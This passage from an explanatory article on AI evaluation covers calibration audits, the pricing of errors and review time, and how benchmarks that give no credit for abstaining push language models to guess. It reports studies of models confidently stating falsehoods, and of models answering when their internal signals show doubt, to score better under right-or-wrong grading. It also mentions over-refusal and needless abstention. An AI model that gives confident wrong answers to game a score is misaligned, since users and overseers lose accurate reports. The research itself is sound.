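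Because ε is in the numerator, the floor falls as errors become rarer, and it rises only as a proportion of the error rate. The formula therefore doesn't support the simple claim that better models are harder to audit. The table sets L to 1 and ignores constant factors, so its numbers show the pattern rather than exact requirements.

| AI's error rate | Floor with 10,000 marked answers | Floor divided by error rate | Answers needed for a floor of half the error rate |
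|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 points | 0.2 | 800 |
| 1% | 1.0 point | 1.0 | 80,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 points | 4.6 | 8,000,000 |

Whether auditing gets harder therefore depends on how precisely users need to know the error rate. In the housing office, misjudging the error rate of unread drafts by one percentage point puts the estimated value of each draft off by 0.11 letters, whether the true rate is 10% or 1%. For this office, auditing gets easier as the AI improves. Wang's conclusion does apply to an organisation that responds to a tenfold drop in errors by giving the AI work where each error does ten times the harm, because it then needs to know the error rate ten times more precisely.

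Some of Wang's other claims depend on strong assumptions. The floor describes the worst case among all smooth patterns of miscalibration, and the lower bound requires confidence scores to cluster around the AI's overall accuracy. The theorem also doesn't specify the constant factor, so it shows how the floor changes but not its exact height. Wang sets the constant to 1 when he judges particular benchmarks. He also uses the calibration floor to judge differences in accuracy, which is easier to measure than calibration, and concludes that 77% of the comparisons between three models on individual subjects are noise. For a different set of comparisons, between leading models, he used the ordinary margin for accuracy and found that only 23% were unverifiable or marginal.

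Wang also claims to prove that an AI judge without an answer key provides no information about calibration. The proof compares two hypothetical cases in which the judge is given identical questions and answers, but the answers' accuracy differs. In the version with the strongest bound, accuracy differs from confidence by 100 percentage points at every confidence level, which is impossible for a system that states 90% confidence. A version with smaller gaps is valid, but it still assumes that the judge has no information about the subject. A judge that can name the capital of Illinois can recognise a wrong answer without a key. The argument does show that people must test the judge against known answers before relying on it.

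Auditors can lower the floor by choosing which confidence levels to examine instead of taking answers as they come. Wang proves that the floor then falls to about √(ε/m) and no longer depends on L. With 10,000 answers and a 1% error rate, the floor is 0.1 percentage points instead of 1.

A user who knows their threshold doesn't need the whole calibration curve. At a catch rate of 50%, the housing office should send drafts unread if they are more than about 98% likely to be right. It can take a random sample of the drafts with stated confidence above 98% and count the errors. If it finds none in about 150 drafts, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all drafts in that confidence range are wrong.

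## How can errors and checking be given a price?

Audits can show how many errors escape, but not how much harm each one does. The housing office example used invented prices for escaped errors, repairs and abstentions. A real office can time the work of checking and repairing, but the harm from an escaped error is harder to measure because it often comes later and falls on someone else.

Evaluators have four main ways to set this exchange rate, or to avoid setting it. The table applies each to the housing office.

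| Method | What the office might conclude | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ask people what trade they would accept | Preventing one wrong letter is worth writing ten by hand | People disagree, and nobody may think to ask the tenants |
| Grade errors by severity | A wrong hearing date is as bad as 24 misspelt street names | Somebody still has to choose the weights |
| Price errors in money | A wrong letter costs £150 | Some losses never appear in a budget |
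| Report a break-even figure | At a 50% catch rate, System X is better only if an escaped error is less bad than writing 1.4 letters | The reader still has to judge whether the harm is above or below it |

An evaluator could ask the office's manager how many letters staff should write by hand to stop one wrong letter from reaching a tenant. The evaluator could also ask how likely a draft must be to be right before the manager would send it unread, much as clinical researchers ask a urologist for a threshold probability. A manager who answers "ten letters" and "99%" has valued the harm of a wrong letter very differently each time, because ten letters implies a threshold of about 91% and a 99% threshold implies a harm of 99 letters. Asking both questions is useful because either answer alone would have looked reasonable.

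### Prices in money

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, put the question in dollars. Their price of error is the amount a user would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The price of latency is what the user would pay to get an answer one second sooner, and the price of abstention is what they would pay to avoid getting no answer. The cost of a question is then:

Running cost + (seconds of delay × price of latency) + price of error, if the answer is wrong + price of abstention, if there is no answer

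The prices depend on what the AI system is used for. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that an error in a hospital's medical notes probably costs over $100, while a minute's delay costs perhaps $1. For a shop's search engine, an error might cost $1, but a delay of a tenth of a second matters because customers leave slow websites.

If running costs and delays are small, this reduces to Chow's rule, which says the system should answer when its chance of error is below the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error. Suppose an abstention costs a hospital $10 because a doctor then writes the note, and an error costs $100. The system should answer if it is less than 10% likely to be wrong. The rule doesn't account for checking, so a hospital whose doctors read the notes should replace the $100 with the average cost of an error after checking. If the doctors catch half the errors and each repair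 costs $5, an error costs $52.50 on average, and the system can answer with up to a 19% chance of error, ignoring the time spent reading.

On difficult mathematics questions, Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were worth their higher running cost once a mistake cost more than $0.01. When they also priced delay at $10 a minute, the threshold rose to $10 per mistake. They conclude that businesses automating meaningful work should usually choose the most accurate model, because errors will cost far more than running it.

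### What does a misdiagnosis cost?

Zellinger and Thomson use the example of a misdiagnosis to show how a business could estimate its price of error. They state an estimate of about $1,000, but their calculation gives $333.

One estimate of the cost of a diagnostic error starts with the average malpractice payout, about $500,000. A doctor faces a malpractice claim about once every 13.5 years and makes roughly 100,000 diagnoses in that time. If one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, the doctor makes 1,000 errors per claim. Two thirds of claims follow a genuine error, so there is one such claim for every 1,500 errors. Dividing $500,000 by 1,500 gives an expected malpractice cost of about $333 per error.

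The estimate would rise from $333 to $1,000 if one diagnosis in 300 were wrong instead of one in 100. That is hard to rule out, because the figure of one in 100 is a guess based on a finding that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. The difference doesn't affect the decision to use the reasoning models, since both prices are far above the $10 at which they became worthwhile. It could affect the decision to have a doctor review an AI diagnosis. If a review costs $10 and catches half the errors, then ignoring repair costs, it is worthwhile when more than 6% of AI diagnoses are wrong if a misdiagnosis costs $333, or more than 2% if it costs $1,000.

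A more serious problem is that malpractice payouts don't measure patients' losses. In this calculation, 1,499 of every 1,500 misdiagnosed patients receive nothing, though some lose their health. If one misdiagnosis in 100 did $500,000 worth of harm, the average harm would be $5,000, and the same review would be worthwhile above an error rate of 0.4%. Payouts suit Zellinger and Thomson's purpose because they define the user as the organisation that deploys the AI, but a public evaluator would have to include what patients lose. Even for the deploying organisation, $333 may be too high, because the calculation counts every claim as an average payout.

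For uncertain prices, they recommend calculating the best model at each of a range of prices, much as a decision curve does for thresholds.

### Medical errors weighted by harm

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed of several recent medical benchmarks that grade errors by severity. It uses 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three doctors rated each action on a nine-point scale. Recommending a harmful action or leaving out a necessary one is an error, and an error counts as severe only if all three doctors rated it so.

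The main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. Wu and colleagues searched a grid of possible weights and chose the lowest ones at which small changes hardly affected the ranking of the models. They did not ask anyone how many mild errors equal a severe one. Their method protects the ranking against small disagreements about the weights, but not against large ones. Suppose that in 100 cases one system makes 50 mild errors and one severe error, while another makes 10 mild errors and three severe ones. The first system is better only if a severe error is worse than 20 mild ones.

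In tests on 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These figures measure the harm if the doctor follows the advice exactly, without checking it. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study in which 101 doctors wrote plans for the same cases with and without AI. The doctors did better with AI, but they often left out good advice it gave and scored lower than many of the AI systems alone.

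The raters considered only medical harm to the patient, so a needless scan that did no physical harm would count for little, however expensive it was. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) covers seven kinds of harm, including economic harm. It also replaces the doctors with a jury of language models, which makes grading cheaper, but the weights still need a justification from outside the benchmark.

Wu and colleagues' work also helps set the penalty for abstaining. They calculated that if the doctor did nothing, this could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, more than with any AI they tested. If nobody acts when an AI abstains, abstaining on all these cases would be worse than giving the worst system's advice. If a competent doctor takes over, the penalty need only cover the doctor's time and any harm from the delay. The penalty should also depend on the request. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of harmful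 omissions in medical answers, criticises existing penalties for excessive refusal because they treat refusing to tell a joke like refusing to assess how urgently a patient needs care.

### Review time in GDPval

Checking is easier to price than harm because an evaluator can time it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) reports review times for OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. On the 220 tasks in the public set, a professional needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a draft. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce one. Experts who compared its drafts with other professionals' work, without being told which was which, judged GPT-5's draft better 39% of the time.

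Suppose a professional asks GPT-5 for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft is worse than their own work would be. The average time is:

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) = 360 minutes

This is 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. If the professional keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough, the average time is (4.5 + 109)/0.39 = 291 minutes, which is 1.39 times as fast. Drafts have to be good enough at least 28% of the time to make up for the time spent reviewing them. GPT-4o's drafts were good enough only 12.5% of the time, so using it made the work slower.

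Leaving out review changes the price as well as the speed. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) calculates the average cost of a right answer by dividing the cost of one attempt by the chance that it succeeds. GPT-5's drafts cost about $0.76 each, so a good one costs about $2. Adding $86 for each review raises that to about $222, compared with $361 for a professional working alone. Cost-of-pass suits tasks where a wrong answer is obvious and harmless, such as code that has to pass a reliable automatic test. It leaves out the harm from wrong answers, so if drafts from Systems X and Y cost the same to produce, X ranks first regardless of how many tenants miss their hearings because of errors.

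GDPval's estimate of 1.12 assumes that a professional starts from scratch whenever GPT-5's draft loses the comparison. This is pessimistic, because when other experts graded a sample of the losing drafts, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar", and they called only about 29% bad or catastrophic. If professionals redid only that share of the losing drafts, they would work about 2.2 times as fast as without AI. Lijo calculates the upper limit by assuming that fixing a draft takes no time. The professional then spends only the 113.5 minutes needed to generate and review it, so the work is 404/113.5 = 3.56 times as fast. A more accurate model can't raise this limit, but halving the review time would nearly double it, to 6.8.

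The calculation also assumes that the professional recognises every inadequate draft. If they missed half of these drafts, they would redo fewer tasks, and the speedup would rise from 1.12 to 1.71. Measured by time alone, this would look like an improvement, but clients would receive inadequate work on about 30% of tasks.

Newer models do much better on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that the model's drafts won or tied 84.9% of the time, though this result and GPT-5's may not count ties in the same way. If professionals accepted all of those drafts, and generating and reviewing a draft took as long as with GPT-5, they would work about 2.3 times as fast as without AI. Most of the time they still spent would go on review.

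Other tests of realistic work suggest that people still have a lot to fix in what AI produces. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best models scored 65% on average on tasks from their own research organisation. The next month, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two strongest, met the standard expected of an employee. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators judged Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's on 15.8% of freelance projects. If review took the same share of the time as in GDPval and people redid every rejected project from scratch, trying the AI first would make the work about a tenth slower at that rate.

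METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured people's time directly. Participants had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two AI models. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

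### A break-even figure instead of a price

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose a price can report the price at which the decision changes. Lijo calls this the break-even defect cost:

Break-even error cost = minutes saved per task / extra escaped errors per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, it is worth using as long as each extra error takes less than 18/0.03, or 600, minutes to fix. Health economists use the same kind of ratio when they divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it brings.

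The break-even figure is unnecessary if a tool is both faster and more accurate. If the tool is slower but more accurate, it is worth using only when an error costs more than that figure.

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to using it. On 18 tasks that suited the AI, consultants who had it were about 25% faster and produced better work, so there was no trade-off between speed and quality to price.

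The researchers designed another task so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. Consultants had to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed.

| | Minutes taken | Right answers | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
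| GPT-4 with introduction | 26.2 | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

Consultants who had the introduction saved 11.5 minutes, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Dividing 11.5 by 0.245 gives about 47 minutes saved per extra wrong answer. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 27 to 88 minutes, based on the published standard errors and assuming the two estimates are independent.

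Redoing the task without AI takes about 38 minutes. GPT-4 would therefore have been barely worth using if someone had noticed every wrong recommendation at once and had a colleague redo it, and not worth using if a company had invested in the wrong brand for even a few days. The errors would also have been hard to notice. Graders who didn't know the right answer found the recommendations written with AI more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong.

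The result comes from one task and a 2023 model, so it is weak evidence about AI today. But the same calculation works for any trial that measures the time taken and the errors left in the finished work, and readers can compare its result with their own estimate of the harm from those errors.

The minutes saved must be an average over all the work. Lijo reanalysed a METR trial in which 16 software developers did 246 tasks with or without early-2025 AI tools. A typical task took 19% longer with AI, but total hours rose by 24%. A break-even calculation should use the 24% figure, because it measures the hours an employer pays for.

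### Who bears the cost?

A price depends on whose losses it includes. Suppose that for each escaped error, the housing office loses the equivalent of one letter because it has to answer the complaint, and the tenant loses the equivalent of nine. At a 50% catch rate, an office that counts only its own losses scores System X at 760 and System Y at 748, so it chooses X. The office gains 12 letters' worth of work compared with choosing Y, but tenants receive 30 more wrong letters and lose the equivalent of 270 letters as a result.

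Asking the tenants what they would pay to avoid an error would not fully solve the problem, because someone with £50 in the bank can't offer much to save their home. An evaluator could instead ask them how many handwritten letters one error is worth, since the answer doesn't depend on their savings. The evaluator can also report the office's losses and the tenants' losses separately, which would show a regulator that X is better only for the office.

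### Harms that resist a price

Some people object to pricing such harms at all, because no number of saved letters makes up for a family losing its home over a wrong date. Using the break-even figure partly resolves this objection, since the office can agree, without pricing a home, that a wrong letter is worse than writing 1.4 letters. But a better checker raises that figure, and people could reasonably disagree about whether the average error is worse than writing 45 letters.

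An alternative is to set a maximum rate for each serious type of error, as Lonkar proposes, then use net benefit to choose among the systems that stay below every maximum. This suits harms that people have a right to be protected from, such as losing a case because they never received proper notice of the hearing. But the maximum can't be zero, because human clerks also get dates wrong.

### Rare catastrophes

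Patwardhan and colleagues say their estimates of time saved leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If 61% of drafts lost, that is about 1.8% of all drafts. Suppose reviewers miss half of these and professionals working alone never make such mistakes. By GDPval's estimate, GPT-5 saves 44 minutes per task, so the savings would be wiped out if the average missed mistake did damage worth about 4,800 minutes, or two weeks, of work, which a single case of fraud could easily exceed.

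When a few errors do most of the harm, the average loss depends on errors that a test may never include. Suppose the worst letter the housing office could send would do as much harm as the work of writing 10,000 letters. If an audit of 1,000 drafts found no such letter, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The average loss per draft would then equal the work of writing 30 letters, while a draft can save the work of writing one at most. To show that the average loss was below a tenth of a letter, the office would need to check about 300,000 drafts and find no such letter.

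Severity grades have a similar weakness. If graders mistake a mild error for a severe one, it counts 24 times as much as it should. This is one reason Wu and colleagues required all three doctors to agree.

For these errors, an evaluator can search for the worst failures instead of waiting for them to appear in a random sample, and report them separately from the average. The office can also choose not to use the AI for letters where a catastrophe is possible. If 20 of its 1,000 letters concern evictions, having clerks write all 20 by hand adds at most 20 letters' work.

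## Do AI tests reward a model for saying it does not know?

An office can decide how heavily to count errors, but it can choose only among the models that developers offer. Developers select and tune those models partly by their scores on public benchmarks. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods that a language model states with confidence, to two stages of development. In the first stage, a model learns to predict text, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that it could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage. In the second stage,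 further training could teach the model to say it does not know, but developers judge the results with benchmarks that give no credit for that answer.

### Why guessing wins

Under right-or-wrong grading, a right answer earns one point and anything else, including "I don't know", earns none. An answer with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, so abstaining never scores higher on average than guessing. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance.

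Even with better models, right-or-wrong grading will favour a guess on questions they can't answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no answer that anyone could find.

Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for saying "I don't know", including GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10. Under its grading guide, "I don't know" may score lower than an answer judged fair despite containing invented facts. A separate test for hallucinations can't do much to change developers' incentives when nearly all the tests they compete on reward guessing.

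Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, so its lower score on the ordinary test came from abstaining rather than from knowing less.

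### A penalty that the model can see

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to add an instruction to each question. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, where t is a stated threshold. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The average value of an answer is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is above t, so following the instruction gives the best expected score. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75%, and 9 at 90%. The 2025 paper mistakenly lists the penalty at 75% as 2. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, so the score is ordinary accuracy.

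Some Indian entrance exams penalize wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Those exams state the rule in advance, but AI benchmarks with penalties have mostly applied them without telling the model. If the penalty is hidden, a model that guesses often does well when the penalty is small, while one that abstains often does well when it is large. If the penalty is stated, the best policy is always to answer when the chance of being right is above the threshold t set by the penalty, and to abstain when it is below.

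Kalai and colleagues call this policy behavioural calibration. One sentence in the 2025 paper mistakenly has the model abstain when its chance of being right is greater than the threshold, but the *Nature* version is correct. An auditor can test for behavioural calibration without having the model state a probability, by asking the same questions at several thresholds. If a model gives some answers at a threshold of 75% but withholds them at 90%, between 75% and 90% of those answers should be right.

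### The penalty as an error cost

The average score under this rule is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong answers times t/(1 − t). That is the net benefit formula, with right answers in place of cancers found and wrong answers in place of unnecessary biopsies. A benchmark that states a threshold therefore measures net benefit at that threshold, and one that reports several thresholds gives points on a decision curve. The rule scores the housing office's two systems as follows:

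| Stated threshold | Penalty | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 920 | 850 |
| 50% | 1 | 840 | 830 |
| 75% | 3 | 680 | 790 |
| 90% | 9 | 200 | 670 |

On the original counts, X scores higher than Y up to a threshold of about 54%, and Y scores higher above that. If the office told X the threshold, X might abstain more often and lose less.

If an office checks its drafts, a right answer is worth 1, and neither checking nor abstaining costs anything, the earlier rule for when to answer gives a threshold of t = E/(1 + E). Here E is the error cost after checking. The penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), then equals E.

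An evaluator can therefore calculate the threshold from a description of the checker instead of picking a number. In the housing example, a checker who catches 90% of errors gives a penalty of 1.45 and a threshold of 59%, while one who catches half gives a penalty of 5.25 and a threshold of 84% (the earlier figure of 86% also counted reading time). The calculation also works in reverse, so a benchmark with a 75% threshold suits an office whose checker catches about 74% of errors. A benchmark with no penalty suits only an office with a perfect checker whose repairs take no time or money. No published benchmark seems to set its penalty this way.

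### Are real harms too specific?

Kalai and colleagues considered basing the penalty on real harm but called this "impractical", because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In the later version, they point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. OpenAI's guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Developers would struggle to agree on numbers. Kalai and colleagues argue that the grading is objective if the instructions state the threshold, even when the threshold is arbitrary or random.

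This is a good argument against a single hidden penalty for every use of a general-purpose model. It is a weaker argument against choosing thresholds for a particular use, because a hospital or a housing office can estimate its own costs. An arbitrary threshold can also allow a fair comparison of models without helping a buyer choose one. X wins at 50% and Y wins at 75%, so the buyer needs the result near their own threshold. A benchmark could publish scores at several thresholds so that readers can use the one closest to their own.

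Averaging the scores into one number would be less helpful, partly because a penalty of 9 can outweigh the results at lower thresholds. Kalai and colleagues also describe an equivalent scale that keeps every score between 0 and 1, with 1 for a right answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Averaged evenly over all thresholds, this score rises with the accuracy of the model's best guesses and falls equally with their Brier score. Like the Brier score, the average includes thresholds that no user would hold.

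A more serious limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that real users rarely state a threshold. A model might abstain correctly when told that a wrong answer loses 9 points, yet still guess when a tenant just asks for the date of a hearing. To test whether a model can judge the stakes itself, an evaluator would have to hide the penalty and set it to suit each question, which again requires putting a number on the harm an error would do.

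### How current tests score wrong answers

Some prominent tests now penalise errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its main result is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. Anthropic also reported a net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document on the model's abilities and risks. A net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer and adds one for a right answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this penalty arguably better than none but not appropriate for every use.

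Even this mild penalty changes rankings. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but Artificial Analysis ranked it third by net score, with 20. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 26. With 57% accuracy, a net score of 20 means that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrong.

Scores have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test that November, leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they gave nearly as many wrong answers as right ones. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with a score of 44. In October, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads the harder version with 67.

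Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% incorrectly, so about 87% of the answers it gives are right. That is good enough for an office whose checker catches half the errors. With a penalty of 5.25, Fable 5.2 would score about 16, while always abstaining would score zero. If the penalty were 9 and it answered the same questions, it would score about −29. It could avoid that by answering more selectively, but the test uses only one penalty, so it doesn't show whether the model would do so.

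Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. For Fable 5.2 this works out at roughly 57%, so when it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it declines. A model that declined every question would score a perfect 0%. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. On the new version of the test, two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%.

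Two earlier models show why a buyer needs both numbers. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 43% and 58%. Under Artificial Analysis's definition of hallucination rate, about 40% of Gemini's responses and 33% of Claude's were wrong. Gemini has the higher net score, 14 to 10, but Claude does better for anyone with a threshold above about 60%.

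Tests of longer work are harder to score this way. Artificial Analysis's version of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark gives no credit to a legal document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is stricter than ordinary grading, but a document with an invented case still scores no lower than a missing document, so submitting doubtful work remains the best strategy.

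### Do models respond to a stated penalty?

Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of late 2025 on SimpleQA, with and without a stated scoring rule. They also tried a simple way to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers differ. The table shows accuracy without a stated rule and the score when a wrong answer loses 1 point.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with comparison | Score, rule not stated | Score, rule stated | Score, rule stated, with comparison |
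|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Comparing answers lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would not use it. When wrong answers lost a point, it raised every model's score, even when the models weren't told the rule. A one-point penalty for errors is therefore enough to make this safeguard attractive. Telling the models the rule separately improved scores, most of all for Grok 4 and GPT-5, which had been guessing freely.

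The models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the comparison step, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, changed only the instructions. They told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. They also asked the models to state their confidence and added five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they made the model guess, which showed whether it had been right to abstain.

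On PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the new instructions, it answered 56% of the questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and gave 81% of those that would have been right. But the model was still overconfident, because only 64% of the answers it gave were right, and with these payoffs a model should answer only when it is at least 70% likely to be right.

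Simpler instructions worked less reliably. When told only to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and the much weaker Llama 3 8B answered 0.2%. For GPT-5 mini, though, asking for a confidence level with each answer and discarding the least confident answers worked slightly better than I-CALM. With the same number of answers kept, 32% were wrong instead of 36%.

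Zong and colleagues also announced some extreme payoffs, and the responses suggest that GPT-5 mini wasn't calculating expected values:

| Right | Wrong | Abstain | Best policy | Would-be errors withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | Answer above 70% | 48% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | Answer above 99.4% | 47% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold made almost no difference. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still answered about two thirds of the questions it would have got right, even though abstaining would have scored 40 times as much as a correct answer. A penalty for errors and a reward for abstaining are interchangeable in theory. Kalai and colleagues found in a small comparison that the two ways of stating their rule gave similar results, but they tested penalties only up to 9. An evaluator who states a large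 penalty for errors can't assume that the model will act on it.

### The wording of the abstention

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied abstention in medical multiple-choice questions by replacing the right answer with an option that let the model avoid the three wrong ones. On difficult published cases, GPT-5.2 chose this option more than 50% of the time when it was worded "None of the Above", 25% when it was worded "I don't know" and 20% when it was worded "I need assistance". Choosing at random among the four options would give 25%.

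Guo and colleagues attribute the pattern to training that rewards models for being helpful. Another possible explanation is that the models answer as they would in an ordinary exam, where "None of the Above" can be correct but "I don't know" never earns a mark. The test also stated no penalty for errors. When the researchers offered both options together, GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases. Evaluators may therefore get very different results for abstention depending on which phrase they use.

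Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, removed essential facts from medical exam questions. They found that adding an option to abstain made most models less certain, and had much more effect than removing the facts. A doctor, by contrast, should care more about a missing test result than about the list of choices.

Human annotators then reviewed a sample of these incomplete questions and judged that abstaining was appropriate in 77.6% of them. The model abstained in only 13.2% of the cases where it should have. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71.4% of the time, which Machcha and colleagues take as a sign that it rarely abstains unnecessarily. But abstaining at random would have been right about 78% of the time in this sample. The percentages could come from as few as 49 questions and 7 abstentions, so they are weak evidence about how well the model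 chooses when to abstain.

Abstaining can also mean different things. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) let three models diagnose a patient, request one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. It tested them on 50 synthetic cases, each with a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the evidence revealed, for a total of 200 situations. The models disagreed on what to do in 137 of them. Even with all the evidence, Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more in half the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis in 92%.

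A test that counts both requests and referrals as abstentions would miss this difference. When a housing system asks a tenant for a missing date, the office may lose a few minutes, whereas a clerk has to write the letter if the system hands over the case. The cost of abstaining, a, should therefore be different for each, and so should the threshold for answering.

### Do models have the information they need to abstain?

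A model that guesses may have no internal sign that it is about to be wrong, or it may have one and answer anyway. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such signs inside ten fairly small models, using 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, some answerable and some not. Just before a model produces its first word, it assigns a score to every possible word. The researchers took the highest score among words that don't begin an abstention and subtracted the highest score among words that do. A positive difference means the model is about to answer.

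When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the difference was lower for the unanswerable question about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%. It was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% in the best model to 41% in the worst. The models had useful information about which questions they couldn't answer but often answered them anyway.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision to answer or abstain to about 5% of each model's components. Components in earlier layers tended to favour answering, and the opposing effect of later ones was too weak to reverse this. A small separate program that read these components improved the decision by 12.2 percentage points and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5. The program needs access to a model's internal workings, which most customers don't have. It also addresses only whether a question is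 answerable, while a stated confidence threshold requires an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right.

### Training models to abstain

If grading causes guessing, changing the reward in training should reduce it. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) reports an early experiment on this with three models and two sets of questions. Some versions of the models were rewarded in training only for right answers, while others also lost points for errors, according to a stated threshold. When the test deducted points for errors, the versions trained with penalties scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. This supports Kalai and colleagues' claim that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing. It doesn't show that the models learned to adjust to the threshold, because Qwen3-14B, the largest model, did not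 clearly do better when trained with stated thresholds than when trained with one fixed penalty.

Their main experiment tested Qwen3-14B at thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in its training. At a threshold t, a right answer scored 1 − t, a wrong one scored −t, and abstaining scored 0. The table gives averages over the two thresholds for 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset.

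| Method | Questions answered | Wrong, as a share of answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the threshold, no training | 79% | 43% | −0.141 |
| Best version trained by trial and error | 28% | 22% | 0.009 |
| Filter based on the model's own confidence | 20% | 23% | 0.024 |
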